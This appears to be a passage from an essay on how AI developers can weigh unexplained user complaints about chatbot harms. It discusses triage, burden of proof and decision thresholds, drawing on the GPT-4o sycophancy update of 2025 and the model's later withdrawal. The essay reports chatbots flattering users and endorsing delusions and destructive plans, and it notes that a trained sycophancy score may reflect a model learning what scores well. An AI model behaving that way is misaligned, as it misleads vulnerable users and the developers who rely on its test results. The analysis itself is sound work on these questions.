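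Cohen, Carlo and colleagues (2008), in *Sensitivity to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals*, a letter mostly from campaign groups, argued that the data from one negative study showed real reactions to the signals. Some later research takes such objections into account. A group average could hide a few people who really do react, and a stressful journey to a laboratory could produce symptoms before the test begins. According to *Bioelectromagnetics Research within an Australian Context*, an Australian research centre therefore tests sufferers individually, in places where they feel safe, such as their homes. *A qualitative approach to experiential knowledge identified in focus groups* describes work in which sufferers help design the test. Schmiedchen, Driessen and Oftedal (2019), in *Methodological limitations in experimental studies on symptom development*, looked for flaws that might have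 hidden a real effect as well as flaws that might have created a false one. These are fair ways to treat a doubtful explanation, because a negative result is more convincing if the person who complained had agreed that the test was good.

None of this makes the symptoms imaginary. Eltiti and colleagues call them "very real and often disabling". Rubin and co-authors warn that a narrow focus on electromagnetic mechanisms is unlikely to help patients in the long term. Throwing away a router does little for chronic headaches that the router didn't cause. Likewise, if a chatbot isn't causing someone's illness, taking it away may leave the illness untreated, so the sufferer has as much interest as the company in finding the real cause.

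The negative results from the electromagnetic field studies do not carry over to chatbots. The volunteers could not tell when a field was present, whereas chatbot users read and understand what the chatbot says, and the experiment with flattering chatbots showed that flattering replies can change how people see a quarrel. Rubin and co-authors also had 46 studies that tested the electromagnetic explanation directly, and nobody has comparable evidence on chatbots and delusions.

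### Complaints that researchers could test blind

Some complaints about AI suit a blind test better than others.

| Complaint | Could researchers test it blind? | What the test would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant got worse | Yes, by hiding which version did each task | Whether there are faults too rare to appear in the comparison |
| A companion chatbot became colder | Yes, by asking judges to compare unlabelled transcripts | Whether the change distressed anyone |
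| The colder replies caused distress | Only partly, because the user can see the change | How far the user's expectations contributed |
| A chatbot made someone dependent | Partly, by assigning versions without saying how they differ | Whether the person would be better off with no chatbot |
| A chatbot brought on a delusion | No, because deliberately provoking one would be unethical | Whether the chatbot contributed |

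Researchers can hide an electromagnetic field without weakening it. They cannot do this with the woman's companion chatbot, because hiding the change in tone would remove the very thing that she thinks hurt her. They could instead separate the update from the news of the update by assigning users at random to four groups. These invented figures show the share of each group that reports distress:

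| | No announcement | Announcement of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 5% |
| New version | 4% | 9% |

The announcement alone adds 3 percentage points and the new version alone adds 2, but together they add 7. The remaining 2 points appear only when people both expect a change and get one, so they can't be attributed to suggestion or the update alone. Participants would have to agree in advance that the researchers might mislead them, and the researchers would have to exclude people at serious risk.

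### Limited attention and organised campaigns

A developer could not investigate every report, even if it believed every user. If it treats all reports alike, someone in danger may have to wait behind thousands of complaints about a new menu. If it prioritises issues by the number of reports, anyone who can organise many people can set its priorities. Requiring measurable evidence is a crude way to filter reports, but it does keep the number to investigate small.

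*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies who had involved users in looking for bias and other harmful behaviour in AI products. One asked how to find "the most valuable information" in thousands of reports. Another explained that an ordinary crowdsourcing team would discard answers from a person who contradicts everyone else, but when users are looking for harms, that person may be the only one who has noticed a problem. All 12 had chosen to work with users, so the interviews provide little evidence of what less sympathetic colleagues think. But they suggest why it is a mistake to count reports like votes. A company that does so will overlook the lone report that matters, and organised groups will easily manipulate the count.

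The company can instead sort reports by severity. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports a week, 20 of which concern somebody in serious danger, and its staff can read 500. If they choose at random, they will find one of the 20 on average. Now suppose that the reporting form asks whether anyone has gone to hospital, stopped taking medication or talked about suicide, and that the answers flag 80% of the serious reports and 3% of the others. The staff then have to read about

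0.8 × 20 + 0.03 × 9,980 = 315

reports, and they will find 16 of the 20. They can spend the rest of their time on unflagged reports chosen at random, in case the form has missed a kind of danger that nobody thought of. None of the questions on the form is about cause, so a report can be urgent without explaining anything.

Sorting by severity alone would rank the report from the woman with the companion chatbot near the bottom every week. Her report becomes more important if many other people describe the same change after the same update. Staff can notice that pattern only if they keep the milder reports and group them by version and date.

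Sorting also makes campaigns less effective. If staff merge identical letters, five thousand copies take no more time to read than one. With a user's permission, staff can also check whether a reported conversation took place. A determined group could still invent varied and alarming stories. But the company can't refuse to read reports it can't verify, because a relative such as the sister may have no access to the account.

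A complaint isn't false just because the people making it are organised. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how small business owners worked together to investigate whether the review site Yelp was biased against businesses that did not advertise with it. The owners were organised and had money at stake, but neither fact shows whether they were right.

Limited time justifies leaving some reports unread, but not counting them as unfounded. A company that publishes figures on complaints should list the unread ones separately.

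### Who has to prove what

People who make an accusation normally have to support it, with good reason. A company can hardly prove that its chatbot did not contribute to an illness, so if an unsupported report were enough to find the company at fault, no investigation could ever clear it.

But requiring measured proof means asking users for evidence they do not have. The programmer has her memory and perhaps some transcripts, while the developer knows which version answered her on which day, what else changed that week, and how large a decline had to be for its tests to detect it.

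Kelley Cotter, who studies social media, argues that a platform can use its authority as the expert on its own algorithms to make users doubt what they know and to undermine credible criticism. She coined the term *black box gaslighting* for this. She examined a dispute on Instagram, where influencers suspected the company of *shadowbanning*, or secretly limiting who could see their posts. The company denied it, and the influencers had no reliable way to check.

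"Gaslighting" usually implies intent, so the word is a poor fit for a company that is honestly mistaken. But users can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate deception from the outside. Some Claude Code users felt "gaslit" in 2026 before Anthropic traced their complaints to three of its own changes. A denial can also be true without addressing the complaint. A company may truthfully say it has not changed a model when it has changed the software around it. A platform that never hides posts completely may deny shadowbanning even though it recommends some people's posts less often.

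Privacy limits how thoroughly developers can investigate complaints. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from examining many of the bad answers. Those rules also protect users, and requiring developers to read private conversations to investigate every complaint would itself do harm. A user can let the developer read her own conversations, but she can't give permission for other users' conversations that it might want to compare with hers. For those, the developer would have to rely on aggregate figures.

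The company doesn't have to prove a negative if the questions are narrow enough. The sister could ask which version her brother used, whether it changed during those five weeks, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether other users had reported anything similar. The company can answer these questions without deciding whether it is to blame. If she has described what happened and when, and the company never investigates, the lack of measured proof isn't evidence for or against her explanation.

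### When disbelief is an injustice

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) explains the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term *testimonial injustice* as unfairly discrediting someone's account because of prejudice against their identity. Its example is Flint, Michigan, where the city council decided in 2013 to take the city's water from a polluted river. Residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. The authorities repeatedly dismissed the complaints, and the crisis gained national attention only after academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

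Doubting a user's report is testimonial injustice only if the listener gives her less credibility than she deserves, and does so because of prejudice. A company can doubt the cause of a harm without meeting either condition. The sister saw that her brother had stopped sleeping, but neither she nor anyone else could see what would have happened to him without the chatbot. A reviewer who tells her that the cause is unknown would have to tell a professor of psychiatry the same thing if the professor had written the letter.

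Doubting the suffering itself is different, because the woman with the companion chatbot knows better than any reviewer whether she has been crying. If a reviewer dismisses her report because he thinks people who befriend chatbots are pathetic, he is treating prejudice as evidence, and Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice seems to apply. A reviewer who dismisses everyone's distress equally is careless and perhaps callous, but he is not committing testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. One could test a reviewer for this prejudice by sending him the same account of lost sleep, attributed to a married engineer who blames a noisy server room.

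Psychiatric illness makes reports harder to judge because it can affect what a person believes. The man with the physics theory is presumably wrong that powerful people want to suppress his discovery, but he may be right that the chatbot called him a genius, which a reviewer can check in the transcript. A reviewer should judge his claims one at a time. A general rule against believing people with a psychiatric history would discard much of the evidence, including many of the first-hand reports to the Human Line Project. They may also be the people a chatbot is most likely to harm.

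Fricker also describes *hermeneutical injustice*, in which people struggle to make an experience understood because their society lacks the concepts for it. According to Kay and colleagues, such gaps arise because dominant groups have shaped the shared concepts. The woman might meet something similar in a reporting form that offers only "offensive", "inaccurate" and "dangerous", since none of these describes a friend who has begun to sound like a bank. A new experience may lack a name without anybody having been unjust, but the complaint of injustice becomes stronger if the developer keeps choosing the categories without consulting the people who have to use them.

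### The authority of scores

Even a fair-minded reviewer may give test scores too much weight because everyone around them does. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that ordinary practices can cause injustice even if nobody intends it. Researchers compete for high scores, regulators ask for them and journalists report them. Together they turn a limited measurement into public evidence that a system is safe. Users then depend on scores they cannot meaningfully contest or audit, and qualitative assessments of harm seem less important. Branford and Kraft call this injustice avoidable because the largest companies have the power to change the practice.

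Opponents of discounting unexplained reports cite some evidence that benchmarks deserve less trust than they are given. In a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half used a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition. Slightly fewer than half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

The interviews with practitioners show how a preference for numbers can lead people in a company to dismiss other evidence. One practitioner could not say what percentage of users disliked their recommendations and offered "a complex story" instead, which a product manager called "distracting and counterproductive". But five of the 12 said they collected users' own words partly to persuade colleagues, and one found that bad experiences moved business owners far more than figures did. So stories can persuade people in a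 company, at least if an employee is willing to bring them to the right person.

This critique is a reason to trust benchmarks less, but not a reason to believe any particular complaint. Branford and Kraft are concerned mainly with less powerful researchers and with communities that popular benchmarks neglect, and they present no evidence about users in distress. Scores also help outsiders hold a company accountable. If developers could answer criticism with anecdotes instead, they could easily select favorable ones. It seems better to let users influence what benchmarks measure, as the users whose chat logs went into DelusionEval did.

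### Faults that users find first

Users sometimes find faults that professional testers have missed. Shen and colleagues use the term *everyday algorithm auditing* for cases in which people notice a problem during ordinary use, tell others about it and test possible explanations. In one of their 15 cases, a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's software cropped the colleague out of the preview. Other users tried pictures of their own and published evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

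The researchers also cite a team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in software that writes captions for images. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches. Testers may lack the background to recognise such a mistake, or may not foresee how people will use the product. One practitioner interviewed, for example, said that nobody developing a certain language product spoke the language.

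These cases show that users can be right when a company's tests have found nothing, but not how often this happens. Shen and colleagues started from prominent cases and looked for more in the news and on social media, where a mistaken complaint is less likely to attract lasting attention. Some of the users were also experts, including a professor of government and technology who found her own name beside an advertisement suggesting an arrest record and then investigated it formally.

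The faults in these cases were also easy to show to other people. Anyone could upload a picture and see how Twitter cropped it. The programmer can similarly share a task that her assistant used to complete. The sister has no such demonstration, so the record of everyday auditing supports her explanation much less than the programmer's.

Even a fault that is easy to see may have more than one explanation. An entrepreneur noticed that the credit limit on his Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although she had a higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. These details made the gap suspicious, but one couple's figures could not establish that the software had treated her worse because she was a woman. That would require the lender's data on many other customers, which the couple did not have.

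### Harm and explanation

Flint residents and people with electromagnetic hypersensitivity both reported real problems, and each group blamed a particular cause. Measurements supported the residents' complaints about the water. Blind tests did not support electromagnetic fields as the cause of the other group's headaches, though the headaches were real. Nobody could have told the two cases apart by asking people how badly they were suffering or how sure they were of the cause.

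Doubt about what caused a harm is therefore no reason to doubt that it happened, and evidence that it happened does not prove that the user's explanation is right. The company can tell the sister that it accepts her brother became seriously ill but does not know whether its chatbot contributed. It can look at the transcripts without first asking her to prove that the chatbot did.

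## Deciding what to do before the cause is known

A company may accept that the sister's brother fell ill without knowing whether its chatbot contributed. It still has to decide whether to change anything, and waiting for proof has consequences too. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's measurements but some of the company's testers had doubts.

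### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, which OpenAI hoped would help the model make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI then gave the combined model its usual review, which included offline evaluations, hands-on "vibe checks" by experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version.

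No test in the review tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the pre-launch checks. The expert testers did not name sycophancy, though some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

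OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It launched the update, citing the positive response of users in the A/B test. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they gave it, and VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

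OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and admitted that the testers had noticed something its other measures could not detect. Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic to OpenAI. He estimates that it had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and nearly all of them looked strong. He writes that models that feel odd are common and that it can be very hard to work out why they feel that way. He also rejects the theory, which he had heard from respected colleagues, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose.

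How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about half of the candidates, their unease is weak evidence. But even weak evidence can justify a short delay when the delay does little harm. OpenAI had expected the update to be so subtle that it did not announce it, so by its own estimate users would have lost little by waiting a few more weeks.

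### Approval and complaints

OpenAI's explanation of the fault also shows why the A/B test was a poor guide. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, one or more *reward signals* rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data had probably made the shift worse.

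So OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, and then judged it by that approval. More thumbs-up ratings would show that the training had worked, but they could come from better or more flattering answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first notice about the rollback, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

An average can also rise while a few people are having a terrible time. Suppose 70% of users approve of the old version. The new version raises approval to 73% among 99.9% of users and lowers it to zero among the remaining 0.1%. Overall approval is then

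0.999 × 73% = 72.9%,

which looks like a clear improvement. In a small test, the unlucky users may not appear at all. If the new version seriously harms one user in 10,000 and 5,000 people try it, there is about a 61% chance that none of them is harmed.

A complaint with a transcript is a different kind of evidence. One conversation in which the chatbot praises a plan to stop taking medication shows that it can do this, however many other users are happy, but not how often it does. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. That fits the GPT-4o case, but not the many reports from people who blamed phone masts for their headaches.

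### Whether OpenAI kept its commitment

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its review.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the test scored replies the same way, some of the improvement may only show that the model learned which replies score well.

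OpenAI had no comparable test for emotional dependence when it launched GPT-5. The company said such situations were particularly hard to measure, partly because they seemed rare. A family suing OpenAI called the testing described in the system card woefully inadequate in legal filings cited in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*.

By October OpenAI had built the missing tests, and it ran them on the August version of the model as well. The scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are the shares of replies that did not break its policies:

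| Test | Version of 15 August | Version of 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The August version was bound to do poorly on tests built from existing models' failures, but for seven weeks ChatGPT's default model did have a serious weakness that no launch test had covered. The size of the improvement is less certain. In the table, bad replies about emotional reliance fell by 95%. Neowin's *OpenAI says GPT-5 can recognize and respond to mental health crises* reports another OpenAI comparison, with GPT-4o as the baseline, in which they fell by 42%.

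GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, tested the commitment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on emotional reliance in offline evaluations. It also seemed to do worse in early measurements on real users, although with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that it still did better than the August version, and said it would investigate further.

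Doing this did not clearly break OpenAI's promise to consider blocking a launch. OpenAI had never said how large a decline would stop one, and the evidence for this decline was weak. But a promise with no threshold is compatible with both the April launch, which went ahead despite unfavorable impressions because the measurements were good, and the November launch, which went ahead although two measurements were unfavorable.

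OpenAI has continued to improve its testing, and before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 it introduced tests that simulate a conversation over several turns. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 in these tests, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.952 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.992. Offline and online results still disagreed in places, and OpenAI planned to investigate the differences after launch. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, behaves more safely in severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than from an explicit request. Outsiders have trouble judging such claims because OpenAI publishes hardly any detail about what its tests contain, a complaint Willison made about the GPT-5.1 addendum.

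OpenAI has also acted on user complaints about a problem that it acknowledged benchmarks might not detect. Users of GPT-5.2 objected that when they asked ordinary questions, the model told them to take a breath and that they were not broken. According to Data Phoenix, some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI changed the tone in GPT-5.3 Instant.

That was a correction to a model already in use. System cards cannot show whether testers' impressions alone have ever stopped an OpenAI launch, because OpenAI writes them for models it releases.

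### A rule for acting under doubt

A developer can do better than choosing case by case between its testers and its scores. Let *p* be the probability that there is a real fault, *H* the harm that acting would avoid if there is one, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*,

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* / *H*. If the harm is 20 times the cost, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

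In an earlier example, a clean result from a fairly good test lowered the probability of a fault from 30% to about 8%. The expected benefit of acting is then 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 times the cost, so the developer should still act despite the clean result.

A developer that follows this rule will often be wrong. If it acts on a hundred complaints that each have an 8% chance of being right, about 92 will be false alarms. If managers and users treat each false alarm as a blunder, the developer will learn to wait for more evidence than the rule requires.

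*H* covers only the harm that the action would prevent. If restoring the old version would prevent half of the harm, the threshold rises to 10%, and 8% is no longer enough. This can easily happen when a complaint arrives after most of the damage has occurred.

#### Partial and reversible measures

Partial measures often have a lower threshold because they can be much cheaper. Suppose a change to the system prompt costs 5% as much as a full rollback and prevents a quarter of the harm. Its threshold is

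0.05 / (0.25 × 20) = 1%.

OpenAI's change on the Sunday night was a measure of this kind, although the figures here are invented.

Reversible measures lower the threshold in another way, by limiting the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a rollback would cost *C* over ten weeks, and an investigation will settle the matter after one. If there is no fault, the developer brings the new version back after a week and has lost only a tenth of *C*. If there is a fault, it keeps the old version for all ten weeks, pays *C* and avoids harm worth 20*C*. Compared with doing nothing, the rollback is worthwhile when

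*p* × (20*C* − *C*) > (1 − *p*) × 0.1*C*,

which is true for any probability above about 0.5%. Anthropic's decision to roll back a change on Sonnet 4 without ever reproducing the bug there is easy to justify in this way.

The calculation assumes that someone will investigate. If nobody does, a temporary rollback becomes permanent and the threshold returns to 5%. It also assumes that the developer can still roll the model back. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an early study of the reaction to that model's withdrawal, proposes that regulators have a limited period in which to control a model's behaviour, before attachment to the model spreads. After that, changing the model becomes harder because more people object. *C* may therefore grow while a developer waits for better evidence.

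### Harms without an agreed price

The rule works best when the reported harm and the harm from acting on the report are of the same kind. If the coding assistant has a fault, the programmer loses hours of work, and some users would also lose hours to a rollback, so the developer can at least try to compare the two. It is much harder to say how many users would have to get slightly worse answers to equal one man's psychosis. If reasonable people put the reported harm anywhere between 2 and 2,000 times the harm from acting, the threshold for acting lies between 50% and 0.05%, and the rule gives no guidance.

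Sometimes the developer can avoid this problem by calculating how bad the harm would have to be to justify acting. At a probability of 8%, acting is worthwhile if the harm is more than 12.5 times as bad as the downsides of acting. People who could never agree on a price for a suicide may still agree that it is more than 12.5 times as bad as having to use last month's chatbot for a week.

Working backwards does not help with every objection. If a safeguard delays each of 500 million users by one minute, the total delay is about 950 years, much longer than a human life. Simply adding up the delays would therefore let them outweigh one person's death. Many people reject that conclusion because no single user loses more than a minute. They would want the developer to prevent the death first and count the minutes afterwards, and the rule offers no way to decide whether they are right.

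The developer usually estimates *p*, *H* and *C* itself, and it bears much of the burden of acting but little of the harm. Requiring that a risk be measurable, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, can have the same effect as setting *H* to zero until someone develops a test for the harm.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Acting can itself harm users. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most people. Although this was a product launch, it had the effect of a safety recall because it replaced a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one overnight.

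Some users were distraught at losing GPT-4o. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* quotes one who complained of "losing a friend overnight", and reports that the new model was frostier and gave more clipped answers. A user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others had built their work around GPT-4o, and one with a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow.

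Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In September it began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. On 29 January 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February. Some users responded by building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). A homemade copy may preserve the voice a user misses but lack the safeguards OpenAI had added around the original.

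#### What the protesters wanted

Two studies examined posts on X, formerly Twitter, with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The data did not show that these posts were more likely to mention grief or betrayal. Lai suggests that forcing the change on people turned private losses into a collective protest.

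The second study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers a longer period. It collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, 42% asked for access to the model, and only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy.

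Neither study shows how many people suffered or how badly. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, so a fairly small number of people wrote a great deal. Wu's classification is also provisional. In a check of 200 posts that covered only the reasons, one human researcher's agreement with the majority of five models ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 for the main categories. The studies do show that the protesters had several different grievances, and a warmer replacement would have addressed only some of them.

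Users still protested when OpenAI gave about two weeks' warning of GPT-4o's final retirement. Wu found more posts around that date than in August, when OpenAI had removed the model with almost no warning. This comparison does not show that notice is useless, because by the final retirement the protesters were organised and knew that the withdrawal was meant to be permanent. Some of the hurt was easier to avoid. For example, Wu reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration.

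#### Had the new models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), using 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic and romantic attachment to a chatbot. They ran each script five times on three models, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
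|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis and worse at holding back advice. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score for recognising the danger was 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled danger for a loss of empathy.

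Their null result is weak evidence against the users' complaint, because a model can recognise a person's feelings as well as its predecessor did and still sound unfamiliar. The system prompt also told every model to be warm, which would hide differences in how warm each one was by default. The models started each conversation without the months of shared history that users missed, and GPT-5-mini is not the model that replaced GPT-4o for most of the protesters. OpenAI also accepted that users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

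The findings on crises are more useful to a developer because they suggest how some users would have been worse off if GPT-4o had stayed available. A chatbot's charm doesn't help a child in danger if the chatbot fails to recognize the danger.

#### How OpenAI weighed the distress

OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o mainly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and it wanted to focus on the models most people used. It had restored GPT-4o in August because some subscribers needed more time and liked the model's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would feel "frustrating" for some users, though the protesters described something worse than frustration.

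The 0.1% figure is less informative than it looks. It would still be 100,000 people for every 100 million users. It may also understate how many would have chosen the model, since The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had regained access to it. Nor does it measure how much each person stands to lose. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it let most users' approval decide a question about harm to a few.

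Still, a developer cannot keep a model available forever just because some users love it, particularly if it is more dangerous to other people. Suppose a model has 100 million users. Withdrawing it would seriously distress one user in 10,000, and there is a 30% chance that keeping it would make one in 100,000 gravely ill. Withdrawal then causes 10,000 cases of distress and prevents an average of 300 grave illnesses, so it is justified only if preventing one such illness is worth causing about 33 cases of serious distress. A company that responds only to complaints will tend to keep the model, because the distress is close to certain and the users who suffer it will complain, while nobody can identify the people who were spared an illness.

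### Choosing a response

A developer with an unexplained report can log it and wait, investigate, warn users, restrict what the system does, or roll it back. The table uses invented figures to compare four of these responses. It assumes that a real fault would do 2,000 units of harm over ten weeks and that a rollback for all ten weeks would do 100. The last three columns give each response's expected net benefit at different probabilities of a fault.

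| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Threshold | At 1% | At 8% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and wait | 0 | None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn users | 4 | 10% | 2% | −2 | 12 | 56 |
| Restrict | 20 | 60% | 1.7% | −8 | 76 | 340 |
| Roll back | 100 | 100% | 5% | −80 | 60 | 500 |

At 8%, a rollback is better than doing nothing, but a restriction is better still. A rollback would cost 80 units more than the restriction and prevent 800 more units of harm, so the extra step is worthwhile only above 10%. The 5% threshold for a rollback applies when the only alternative is to do nothing. Having a good partial measure available makes it easier to justify some action, though the most drastic step then needs a stronger case.

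Investigating prevents no harm by itself, and it is worth less the longer it takes. Suppose an investigation costs 5 units and always finds the truth, and the developer rolls back only if there is a fault. At 8%, a one-week investigation is worth about 132 units, more than any response in the table. A five-week investigation is worth only 71, because half the harm will already have happened. Restricting the system during those five weeks raises the total to 109. Real investigations can also end without an answer, especially when the question is whether a chatbot contributed to an illness, so the developer should decide in advance what it will do if the cause is still unknown by a set date.

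Logging costs little, but it is useful only if staff record enough to connect the report with later ones.

A warning respects the user's choice, and OpenAI promised in 2025 to publish the known limitations of each update. But people who expect harm may notice more of it or even suffer more, and warnings work badly on those who most need them. The man with the physics theory might have read a notice about flattering chatbots and decided it did not apply to him because he thought his discovery was real.

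Restrictions can protect people at risk while leaving most conversations alone. OpenAI attempted this by sending sensitive conversations to another model, but the switch also interrupted people during their most personal conversations. In about a fifth of the posts with demands in Wu's study, users objected to interventions in the model's behaviour. A developer could reduce the resentment by telling users when the model changes and why.

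A rollback is the most complete remedy if the old version was safe, but it also brings back whatever was wrong with that version. It would restore the voice that the woman with the companion chatbot misses. If that voice was also drawing other users into delusions, the company should not restore it for everyone. It could let her keep the old version for a few months, with a safeguard against dangerous replies and a fixed end date, and meanwhile ask her whether she is sleeping better.
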